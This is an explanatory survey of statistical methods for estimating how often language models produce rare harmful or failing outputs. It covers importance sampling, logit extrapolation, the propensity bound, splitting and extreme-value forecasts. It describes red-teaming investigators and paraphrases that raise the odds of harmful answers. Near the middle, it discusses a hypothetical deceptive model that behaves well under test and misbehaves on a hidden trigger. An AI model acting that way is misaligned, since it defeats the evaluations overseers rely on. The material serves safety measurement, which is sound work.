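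Brute-force sampling provides only a rough check on estimates for rare behavior. Ten hits in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, and a request with a p of 10⁻⁴ would produce only one hit on average. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no brute-force hits from the comparison, so their lowest estimates have no independent check. One of these is a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 will explain how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimate might be this low because compliance is nearly impossible, or because the proposal missed the most likely way of complying.

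With estimates that took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure thousands of prompts and test how much the wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings that kept the harmful meaning and weren't designed to get around safety training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original and 0.19 for the worst paraphrase, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with a different paraphrase. Even if the true values for the originals were as high as 10⁻⁴, both increases would be more than a thousandfold.

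The highest of 25 estimates is probably too high, so new responses provide more convincing evidence. Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to each wording for 100 of the requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful response to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst paraphrases, compared with 11% and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Estimating the chance of harmful behavior for a whole type of request therefore requires averaging over the ways people phrase it. One way to do that is importance sampling over prompts rather than responses.

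Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, as rare as one in a billion. They needed events whose true probability they could find without waiting for them to occur, so most of the events they chose were a particular word appearing in a short passage. A model assigns a probability to that word at every step, even when it outputs another, and adding up these probabilities over many passages gives a precise value for the event's probability. They then trained a separate proposal for each event, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

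On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 128 draws were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability, when that probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. That is a wide margin, but plain sampling with 128 draws would almost always have given an estimate of zero. For probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain sampling would have needed more than 800 times as much compute as the method, even counting the compute used to train the proposal.

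The reduction in compute was much smaller when the event could happen in more ways. For passages that had to contain three given words in any order, the largest reduction was about 11-fold. When such an event had a 0.7% probability, plain sampling needed about 150 times less compute, because the training used more than it saved. A harmful answer can take far more forms than a set of three words, so the 800-fold figure is probably a poor guide to what a safety team could expect.

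### Working up to the rare case in steps

A proposal that is very different from the target model gives unstable weights, but one that is too similar produces the behavior too rarely. Another approach is to study a series of models or distributions between the two.

Pernice and Aranguri do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), a blog post about a method called Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into next-word probabilities. At each word, the method mixes the logits of the original model with those of a version that rarely refuses:

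mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe version

The mixture is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several values of α. When the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose. They therefore fitted a line where compliance was common enough to measure and extended it to α = 1.

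For example, suppose a mixture complies 40% of the time at α = 0.6, 12.6% at 0.65 and 4% at 0.7. Each step of 0.05 divides the rate by about 3.2, so six more steps give an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the original model at α = 1. A researcher could get this estimate from a few hundred responses, while plain sampling would need about 25,000 to expect one compliant response.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a small model, using prompts from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. They kept the prompts on which the model had never complied in 100 responses, then tried to predict which of these would produce at least one compliant response in 100,000. Their method ranked the prompts as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses. This doesn't show that its probability estimates are accurate, because a method can rank prompts well even if all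 its estimates are ten times too high. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

The weakest part of the method is its assumption of a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri observed the line in one pair of models and say that it may not hold elsewhere. With 100 responses at each α, the researcher can rarely measure a compliance rate much below 1%, so estimates of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ depend on extending the line beyond the data. In the example, if the decline became half as steep after α = 0.7, the true probability would be about 1.3 × 10⁻³, more than 30 times the estimate. The method has the advantage of needing only a pass or fail for each attempt, not access to the weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole test procedures, such as a long conversation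 in which an investigator keeps trying to elicit the behavior.

Physicists have dealt with similar problems for decades, such as simulating a material that very rarely changes state. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts their methods and divides the work into three stages. The researcher defines the rare event by a measurable property of a response, estimates its probability, and then examines the rare responses to see what they have in common.

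They applied this to a small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. Their measure was a readability score based on the lengths of words and sentences. The sampler starts with a finished story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors unreadable text. In effect, it draws from a tilted distribution in which the chance of each story is proportional to

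P(y) · exp(λS(y))

where S is the score and λ sets how strongly the rule favors a high one. Dorman and colleagues raised λ in ten steps, then combined the stories from all the steps with ordinary ones, reweighting to undo the tilt. For about the same amount of generated text as 4.2 million ordinary stories, they could estimate probabilities for scores that never appeared in the ordinary sample. Some of the estimates for the most extreme scores were still unstable. Running the sampler for twice as long changed them by nearly their own size, so they may be right only to an order of magnitude.

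In the third stage, the hardest stories to read were often highly repetitive nonsense, which a probability alone would not have revealed. One story, about a character called Trurururu, repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model assigned such text quite a high probability once it had begun. Dorman and colleagues point out that counting repeated word fragments could catch these failures early, without waiting for a complete story to score.

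The method needs only the model's responses, so an outside researcher could in principle use it on a commercial model whose internals are secret. But it depends on a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to the rare event. A polite refusal and a hesitant one may both score zero for harm, and the sampler would then have no basis for favoring the one closer to compliance. When Yang and colleagues tried this sampler on their word-appearance events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

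### The propensity bound

An investigator that is learning to write prompts has the same difficulty with scores of zero. If nearly every response is a refusal, nearly every prompt earns the same reward, and the rewards don't show which prompts are closer to working. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, proposed the propensity bound, or PRBO, as a solution in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), by Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, the method samples responses from a modified target model that shows the behavior more readily. It then adjusts the reward according to how likely the original model was to give those responses.

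The derivation begins like importance sampling. Write E_P for an average over the target model's responses and E_Q for an average over the proposal's. Let S be the judge's score and λ a positive number that sets how much the score counts, as in the tilted distribution. Then

E_P[exp(λS)] = E_Q[exp(λS + log P − log Q)]

because exp(log P − log Q) is simply the weight P/Q. Now take the logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a rule called Jensen's inequality, so

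log E_P[exp(λS)] ≥ E_Q[λS + log P − log Q]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. A researcher can estimate it from the proposal's responses alone, without ever seeing the target model misbehave.

The earlier example shows how the propensity bound differs from importance sampling. If the scores are chosen so that exp(λS) is 1 for the two bad responses and 0 for all others, the left-hand side of the bound is log p. The weights are again 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, each appearing half the time. Importance sampling averages the weights and gets the true value of p, 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, while the propensity bound averages their logarithms and gets the logarithm of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is a correct lower bound on p, but it is only about a fifth of the true value.

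With more ordinary scores, such as 1 for a bad response and 0 for a harmless one, the harmless responses add to the left-hand side too. If the right-hand side comes to B, the conclusion is that

p ≥ (exp(B) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1)

In the example, setting exp(λ) to a million gives a minimum of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Setting it to 10,000 makes B negative, and the bound then implies nothing. A propensity bound is therefore hard to interpret as a rate without knowing λ and the scoring scale.

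Averaging logarithms makes the bound less accurate but also makes it useful for training. Suppose one prompt gives a certain bad response a probability of 10⁻¹² and a better prompt gives it 10⁻⁹. If the investigator sampled 100 responses to each from the target model, it would almost certainly get 200 refusals and no sign that the second prompt was better. The proposal supplies the bad response directly, and the bound includes log P for that response, so the better prompt scores higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes this as a smoother reward in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

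Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm, according to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. In tests by Burzyński and colleagues, however, investigators trained with the bound on a single difficult behavior mostly failed, often because they kept refusing to write the prompts. When trained on several behaviors together, they had the highest success rate of the three methods compared.

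The summary calls the propensity bound a lower bound on "how often and how much" responses meet a criterion. "How often" refers to frequency across repeated responses to the same prompt or, after averaging, across responses to the prompts an investigator writes. It doesn't refer to how often real users get such responses, because the formula has no term for D(x), the prompt's share of real requests.

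### Why low numbers are harder to trust than high ones

A lower bound can give a developer reason to worry, but it can't show that the behavior is rare. If the bound on a prompt is 1%, the model fails at least that often. If it is 10⁻⁹, the true probability could be 10⁻⁹ or one half, because a poor proposal can make the bound arbitrarily low.

Importance sampling estimates p itself, but it has a similar weakness. The weights are never negative and their long-run average is at most p, so by Markov's inequality the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times p or more. A researcher whose estimate is 10⁻³ can therefore be 95% confident that p is above 5 × 10⁻⁵, provided that the judge is right about the hits. This holds for any proposal, including one that misses some of the bad responses. There is no matching limit on how far p can lie above the estimate, and the lopsided proposal gave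 an estimate 100 times too low in most runs.

In theory, a researcher can get an upper bound by averaging log P − log Q over the target model's own bad responses, in their natural proportions, instead of over the proposal's. In the two-response example, this gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the true value. But it requires a fair sample of the target model's bad responses, which is hard to collect when they are rare. In 2024, Stephen Zhao and colleagues used lower and upper bounds together in work on sampling from language models. Their upper bounds also needed at least one exact draw from the distribution that is hard to sample.

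Plain sampling gives a dependable upper limit on the probability of the behavior, but it can require a great many responses. If none of n responses shows the behavior, the probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a developer needs three million responses without it to rule out a probability of 10⁻⁶ on a single prompt. Importance sampling can replace plain sampling only if there is some other reason to believe that the proposal distribution covers all the likely ways of misbehaving.

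That belief is harder to justify if the developer has also used a proposal to fix the model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a proposal to find a model's low-scoring outputs, then trains the model to produce them less often. This is a sensible use of rare-event sampling, but the training acts on the failures the proposal can find. If the developer then measured p with the same proposal, the estimate could fall much further than p itself. A fairer test would use a proposal built differently, along with as many plain samples as the developer can practically draw.

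## How can the frequency be estimated over a whole distribution of prompts?

To estimate how often a model fails, a researcher has to average over a whole reference distribution of prompts. The failures may occur on so few of these prompts that a random sample contains none. An investigator is good at finding such prompts, but it writes them far more often than users do. Importance sampling can correct for this difference, using the same arithmetic that corrects for responses drawn from a less safe model.

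### Turning a search into an estimate

Write π(x) for the chance that the investigator writes prompt x. Multiplying and dividing each term of the frequency by π(x) gives

frequency over D = Σ D(x) · p(x) = E_π[p(x) · D(x)/π(x)]

where E_π is an average over the investigator's prompts. The researcher sends each prompt once and, as before, averages the weights, which are D(x)/π(x) for a success and zero for any other response.

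Suppose an investigator succeeds on 30% of its attempts and writes each of its prompts 10,000 times as often as users do. Each success then has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated frequency over D, the distribution of users' prompts, is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Reports on searches usually give only the 30%, which is the frequency over π, the investigator's own distribution. Readers can't calculate the frequency over D from that figure without the weights.

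Researchers can often calculate π(x), the probability that the investigator writes prompt x. If the investigator is an open model, π(x) is the product of its next-word probabilities. The investigator can learn from its results during the search, as long as the researcher records how likely each prompt was when it was written. But this calculation fails with some common shortcuts. If the software keeps only the best of 25 candidates, the surviving prompts no longer follow the investigator's own probabilities. If the investigator reasons before it writes, many chains of reasoning could lead to the same prompt, and π(x) is the total probability across all of them.

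D(x) is much harder to get for real users, because no formula gives the probability that a user will send a particular message. A log of a million requests is a sample from D, but most long messages in it occur once, and the investigator's prompts probably don't occur at all. A developer could train a language model on the log and use that model's probabilities as D(x). The result would be a frequency over the model's approximation of D, and small errors in each word's probability would multiply over a long prompt.

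### Failures that the investigator never finds

Even when both probabilities are available, the estimate covers only the kinds of prompt that the investigator can write. Suppose that a target model always fails on two regions of D and nowhere else. Region A, perhaps a jailbreak that circulates on a few forums, makes up 10⁻⁶ of requests. Region B, perhaps messages about medical debt in Polish, makes up 10⁻⁴. The true frequency of failure is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

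Now suppose that the investigator writes only prompts from region A, in the same proportions as users do. It writes each of them a million times as often as users, so every weight is 10⁻⁶. Every attempt succeeds, so the estimate is also 10⁻⁶, which is about 100 times too low. On a service with a billion requests a day, the developer would expect 1,000 failures a day and get 101,000. As with a proposal that misses some bad responses, the developer could not detect the error from the data.

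Mixing the investigator's prompts with some drawn from D itself would guard against this in principle, because the estimate would be correct in the long run. But if a tenth of the prompts come from D, a prompt from region B will turn up only once in 100,000 draws on average, and until one does, the estimate will stay near 10⁻⁶.

This worry is realistic because the investigators that Li and colleagues trained tended to settle on a single strategy. Rewarding variety widens the search, but it can't rule out a remaining region B.

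### An experiment with known answers

In their 2024 study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton avoided the problem of the unknown D(x) by choosing distributions that they could write down exactly. Most later work on this question builds on their study. For each of eight distributions, they drew every token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) independently from a fixed list, so D(x) is the product of known token probabilities. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another fragments of Python code, and another random English words, such as "shooting everyone Cor George around responsive employees".

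Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two or four layers that read a prompt and pick the single token with the highest logit. They wanted to estimate how often that would be one particular token. Because the model always picks the top token, whether the target token appears depends only on the prompt. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion. For each prompt distribution, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs. Plain sampling with that budget would almost always give an estimate of zero.

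Two of their four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts the token list at each position separately:

1. It draws a batch of prompts and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target token's logit.
2. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is that estimated effect and T controls how strongly the method favors helpful tokens.
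3. It draws the next batch from the adjusted lists, gives each success the weight D(x)/π(x), and repeats, averaging the estimates from all 256 batches.

This method cannot represent combinations. If the target token wins only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token is helpful by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole prompt instead, and samples prompts in proportion to

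D(x) · exp(L(x)/T)

where L(x) is the target token's logit. It gets there by a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new prompt by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in the desired proportions. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. After discarding the early part of the walk, the method weights the successes as before. It also has to estimate the constant that turns the scores into probabilities, which it does from the same sample.

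The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to its internal values, and extrapolate to the rare event, without searching for a prompt that produces it. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt. It then fits a Gaussian to these gaps and estimates the probability of the rare event as the share of the curve that lies past zero.

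Quadratic Logit Decomposition works on the model's final activations, the list of 512 numbers from which it computes the logits. The method rescales these numbers and splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, one along the direction that matters most for the target token and the other containing the rest. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every other prompt, which turns 65,536 real prompts into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimated frequency is the share of these combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

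For example, suppose that the token wins only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on 1 prompt in 10,000, independently. The true probability is 10⁻⁸, so the token is unlikely to win on any real prompt in the sample. But about 6.6 prompts will have a large first part and about 6.6 a large second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 wins in 4.3 billion combinations, which is 10⁻⁸. This estimate is right only because the parts are independent. Parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and if their large values tend to occur together, the method will miss that.

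Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a loss of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
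| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation, and the random walk was the most accurate method on the largest model, where combinations of tokens presumably matter more. Even the best estimates were rough. Judging by a second measure, squared logarithmic error, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with about 14 for the constant guess. Results varied a lot between distributions. On capitalized fragments of code, the random walk scored 2.30, not far below the constant guess at 2.49.

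The scores also somewhat overstate how well every method works. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer working with a real model has no true probabilities to fit the formula to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

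### Estimating without an example

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the weights can be calculated. It then has the search's main weakness, which is that its estimate stays at zero until it finds a failure.

Finding an input that produces a given output is sometimes infeasible, even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

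The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did this work, wants estimates of that kind for dangerous behavior. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests treating a red team as a distribution over the prompts it produces. A team that has found nothing after a year might still have had a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt. Knowing that probability would be useful, particularly if the model will answer billions of requests.

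The center is mainly concerned about a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and causes harm when it sees a real opportunity. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search over prompts might never find one with the right evidence of the date. But the center argues that even a skilled deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. A harmless model would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic act by accident, so even a crude estimate of the probability of such an act might distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one.

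To get such an estimate, a researcher would look inside the model for the conditions that produce the failure. Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of prompts. If the features are independent, the estimated probability of a flag is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and the researcher doesn't need to find a failing prompt to calculate it. One proposed method starts with a distribution over inputs and passes it through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it replaces the true distribution of activations with a simpler one, such as a multidimensional bell curve. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimated probability of catastrophe.

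The center calls this version fundamentally flawed because each simplification discards information about how a number was computed. In one of its examples, the first layer computes a random-looking bit from the input, and the second layer computes the same bit again and checks that the two match. The bits always match, but the layer-by-layer estimate treats them as independent and gives a 50% chance of a match.

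David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, makes broader objections in a blog post also titled *Low Probability Estimation*. One is that the frequency of failure depends on how people write prompts, which no analysis of the model's weights will reveal. Suppose that a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the chance is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high.

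The center could avoid this by having an attacker look for distributions on which the estimate is high, then training the model to bring the estimate down, instead of aiming for a real-world frequency. Matolcsi finds this more promising, but doubts that anyone can write down a distribution of realistic prompts that includes the right trigger. In an extreme example he borrows from Paul Christiano, who set the center's research agenda, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution built today would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk would be tiny too.

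The calculation may also be infeasible. Accurate estimates of this kind are at least NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. The center replies that it only needs to match whatever information the training process used to produce the model. If training selected for dangerous behavior, the evidence should be recoverable with a similar amount of computation. Matolcsi, who spent a year at the center, writes that he still can't explain what this standard means. He also points out that the center's method performed worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

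The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a 2025 shift in the center's agenda to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says much of the current work postdates Matolcsi's critique. The center has also started a public contest for estimation methods on simple networks with random weights. Success in the contest would resolve some of the doubts about feasibility, but a language model's weights are far from random, and the objection about how people write would remain.

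### Failures in math problems

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to more natural prompts than earlier work, using school math problems with blanks for the names and numbers. In one template, someone makes a drink with sugar and water in a given ratio, and the model has to find the amount of sugar. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each template, all equally likely, so D(x) is again known exactly. The model fails on a prompt if its most common answer over several attempts is wrong.

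The failures clustered around particular values. When the ratio contained one cup of water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons for no reason, and that value accounted for 86% of its failures on the template. On another template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues used this with the cross-entropy method, which starts by filling every blank uniformly at random. After each round, it makes the values in the problems the model got wrong more likely, weighting each failure by D(x)/π(x) so that overrepresented values don't reinforce themselves. After ten rounds, it mixes in some uniform draws as a safeguard and computes the importance sampling estimate.

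To check the results, the researchers had each model answer every version 16 to 40 times, then simulated the sampling from these stored answers. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer draws than uniform sampling for the same precision. That result used the most common of 16 answers. With the most common of 4, the saving disappeared because one-off errors hid the systematic ones. Most savings were more than twofold, but the method barely helped where failures were spread out.

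The estimates distinguished models that would score the same on a normal test. On the template about fish, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%. But even 0.025% is about 25 times the failure rate allowed by the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in the paper's title. The cross-entropy method can't adapt after a round without failures, so the first failures have to come from uniform sampling. Where a model made no errors in a million draws, Kim and colleagues could only give an upper limit of 0.00053%, based on plain counting.

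### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Another approach does not use the model's weights. Suppose that a team wants to know how often prompts from D make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. It draws 1,000 prompts and sets a threshold that only the longest 100 responses exceed, say 900 tokens. It then makes small random changes to the prompts that produced those 100 responses until it has 900 more prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below the threshold. The new group is a sample of D restricted to prompts whose responses exceed the threshold. The team sets a higher threshold that only the longest tenth of this group's responses exceed, and repeats the process.

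If the team does this three times and 400 of the 1,000 prompts in the last group reach 20,000 tokens, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁴

In general, the estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed steps, times the final share. Engineers call this method subset simulation and use it to estimate the probability of rare structural failures. It took 3,700 responses here, 1,000 for the first group and 900 for each of the other three. Plain sampling with 3,700 responses would produce about 1.5 hits on average, for a typical error of about 80%. With subset simulation, the typical error would be about 17% if the prompts within each group were independent. It is larger in practice because each group consists of altered copies of 100 prompts.

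Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's final activations in Wu and Hilton's setting. They raised the target token's score in steps and moved the activations by small amounts, while keeping them typical of a distribution fitted to ordinary prompts. This avoided many of the zero estimates that importance sampling gives, and it doesn't assume, as Quadratic Logit Decomposition does, that the two parts of an activation are independent. Splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer that bias, though it would also spend more time on false alarms.

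In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to commercial models using a framework called RARETRAP. They discuss it alongside earlier research on distributions of inputs, including Kim and colleagues' study and a workshop paper by Amanda Cao and colleagues, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They argue that much of that research ties the rare event to a specific feature of the output or needs access to the model's internals. RARETRAP needs only the response and a score for its severity.

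Splitting also needs prompts that the software can change by small amounts, but text has no obvious small changes. Eshra and colleagues solve this with a surrogate, a small open model whose vocabulary defines the distribution. The surrogate represents every token as a point in space. The software draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, converts them with a fixed formula into 40 points in that space, and replaces each point with the nearest token to form a 40-token prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers changes some of the tokens, so splitting can proceed without any knowledge of the target model.

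They studied two behaviors that waste computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens, and repeating the same phrases almost endlessly. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated chance of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, the behavior was common enough to estimate its frequency directly from the first 200 prompts.

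Splitting mattered more for the commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, and the estimate was 0.0335%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the entire token allowance, so the user would have received no text. Part of the gap between the two models arises because the provider's safety system blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, and a blocked prompt can't produce a long answer. Among the unblocked prompts, Claude's rate would be about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

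Eshra and colleagues checked four of the open-model estimates against plain sampling. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they could check this way, and much rarer events remain untested.

Splitting can also miss a region, because it relies on prompts that are partway to failure. Suppose the prompts around region A produce fairly long responses, while those around region B produce short ones until the failure appears all at once. The first 1,000 prompts have only about a 10% chance of including one from region B. If they don't, each later group will move closer to A, and the estimate will again be near 10⁻⁶. A model with a secret trigger would behave like region B, since a nearly correct trigger has no effect.

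The choice of surrogate can change the result more than the choice of model does. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the chance of an overlong response was 55% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.9% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. For Mistral-7B, the same switch raised the chance from 1.9% to 9%. Each surrogate defines a different D, and none of these distributions resembles what people type, because the method picks tokens by their position in space rather than by whether they make sense together. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models on the same prompts and warn against treating them as estimates of prevalence in deployment.

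## Can a small test forecast behavior over many more prompts?

A sample of ordinary prompts is often too small to contain a failure. If 1,000 prompts with one response each produce no harmful answer, counting shows only that the frequency is below about 3 in 1,000, which still allows about 300 harmful answers in the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. They record how fast the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, then extrapolate to larger samples by assuming that the rise continues. The method of Eshra and colleagues does not extrapolate, because it samples all the way to the failure.

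### Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk

The forecast uses a curve Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches when prompts come from the reference distribution D. If one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, then Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. Jones and colleagues use the curve to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n prompts. Their forecast of it is Q(n).
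- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) is above a threshold. If Q(n) reaches the threshold at n = 50,000, the behavior frequency is 1 in 50,000.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one occurrence when each of n prompts gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Worst-query risk matters most when someone can find the worst prompt and repeat it. Aggregate risk fits ordinary use better, and it depends directly on the behavior's frequency over D, which is the average of p(x). If that frequency is f, the chance of at least one occurrence in n prompts drawn independently from D is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

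### Fitting and extending the line

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude within one test, so the method first converts each one to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 10⁻⁸ has a score of −2.91, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts in D that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores:

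log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. They estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of m prompts, the usual estimate of S at the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1), so the estimate at the highest of 1,000 scores is 1/1,001.

The forecast for n prompts is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so log S is −log n, and the line gives

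−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last step with log n − b instead of log n + b. The minus sign doesn't follow from the line above it, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability then gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the top prompt in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Two points are enough to draw a line, with a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. Between them, −log p fell from 18.4 to 9.2, so it halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Continuing the halving gives the rest of the curve:

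| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 |

The misprinted sign would change the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 1% to 99.9%. It would also give a value of 99.7% for the worst of 100 prompts, although the measured value is 10⁻⁸.

The same curve also gives the behavior frequency and the aggregate risk. It reaches one half at about 5.4 million prompts, so the behavior frequency at that threshold is 1 in 5.4 million. The average of p(x) over the whole curve is about 5.7 in a million, so the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 44%. More than 99% of that average comes from prompts worse than the 1-in-1,000 prompt, so a forecast of the frequency depends almost entirely on the unmeasured part of the line.

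### Tests on dangerous instructions

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out instructions. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. These models date from 2024, so the error rates may not carry over to current models.

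Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁸ by sampling would take billions of responses. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the exact probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A model could give the same information in many other sentences, so this probability is a stand-in for the elicitation probability, a limitation that Angell and colleagues also point out. The sentence's probability can also be extremely small, with charted values as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

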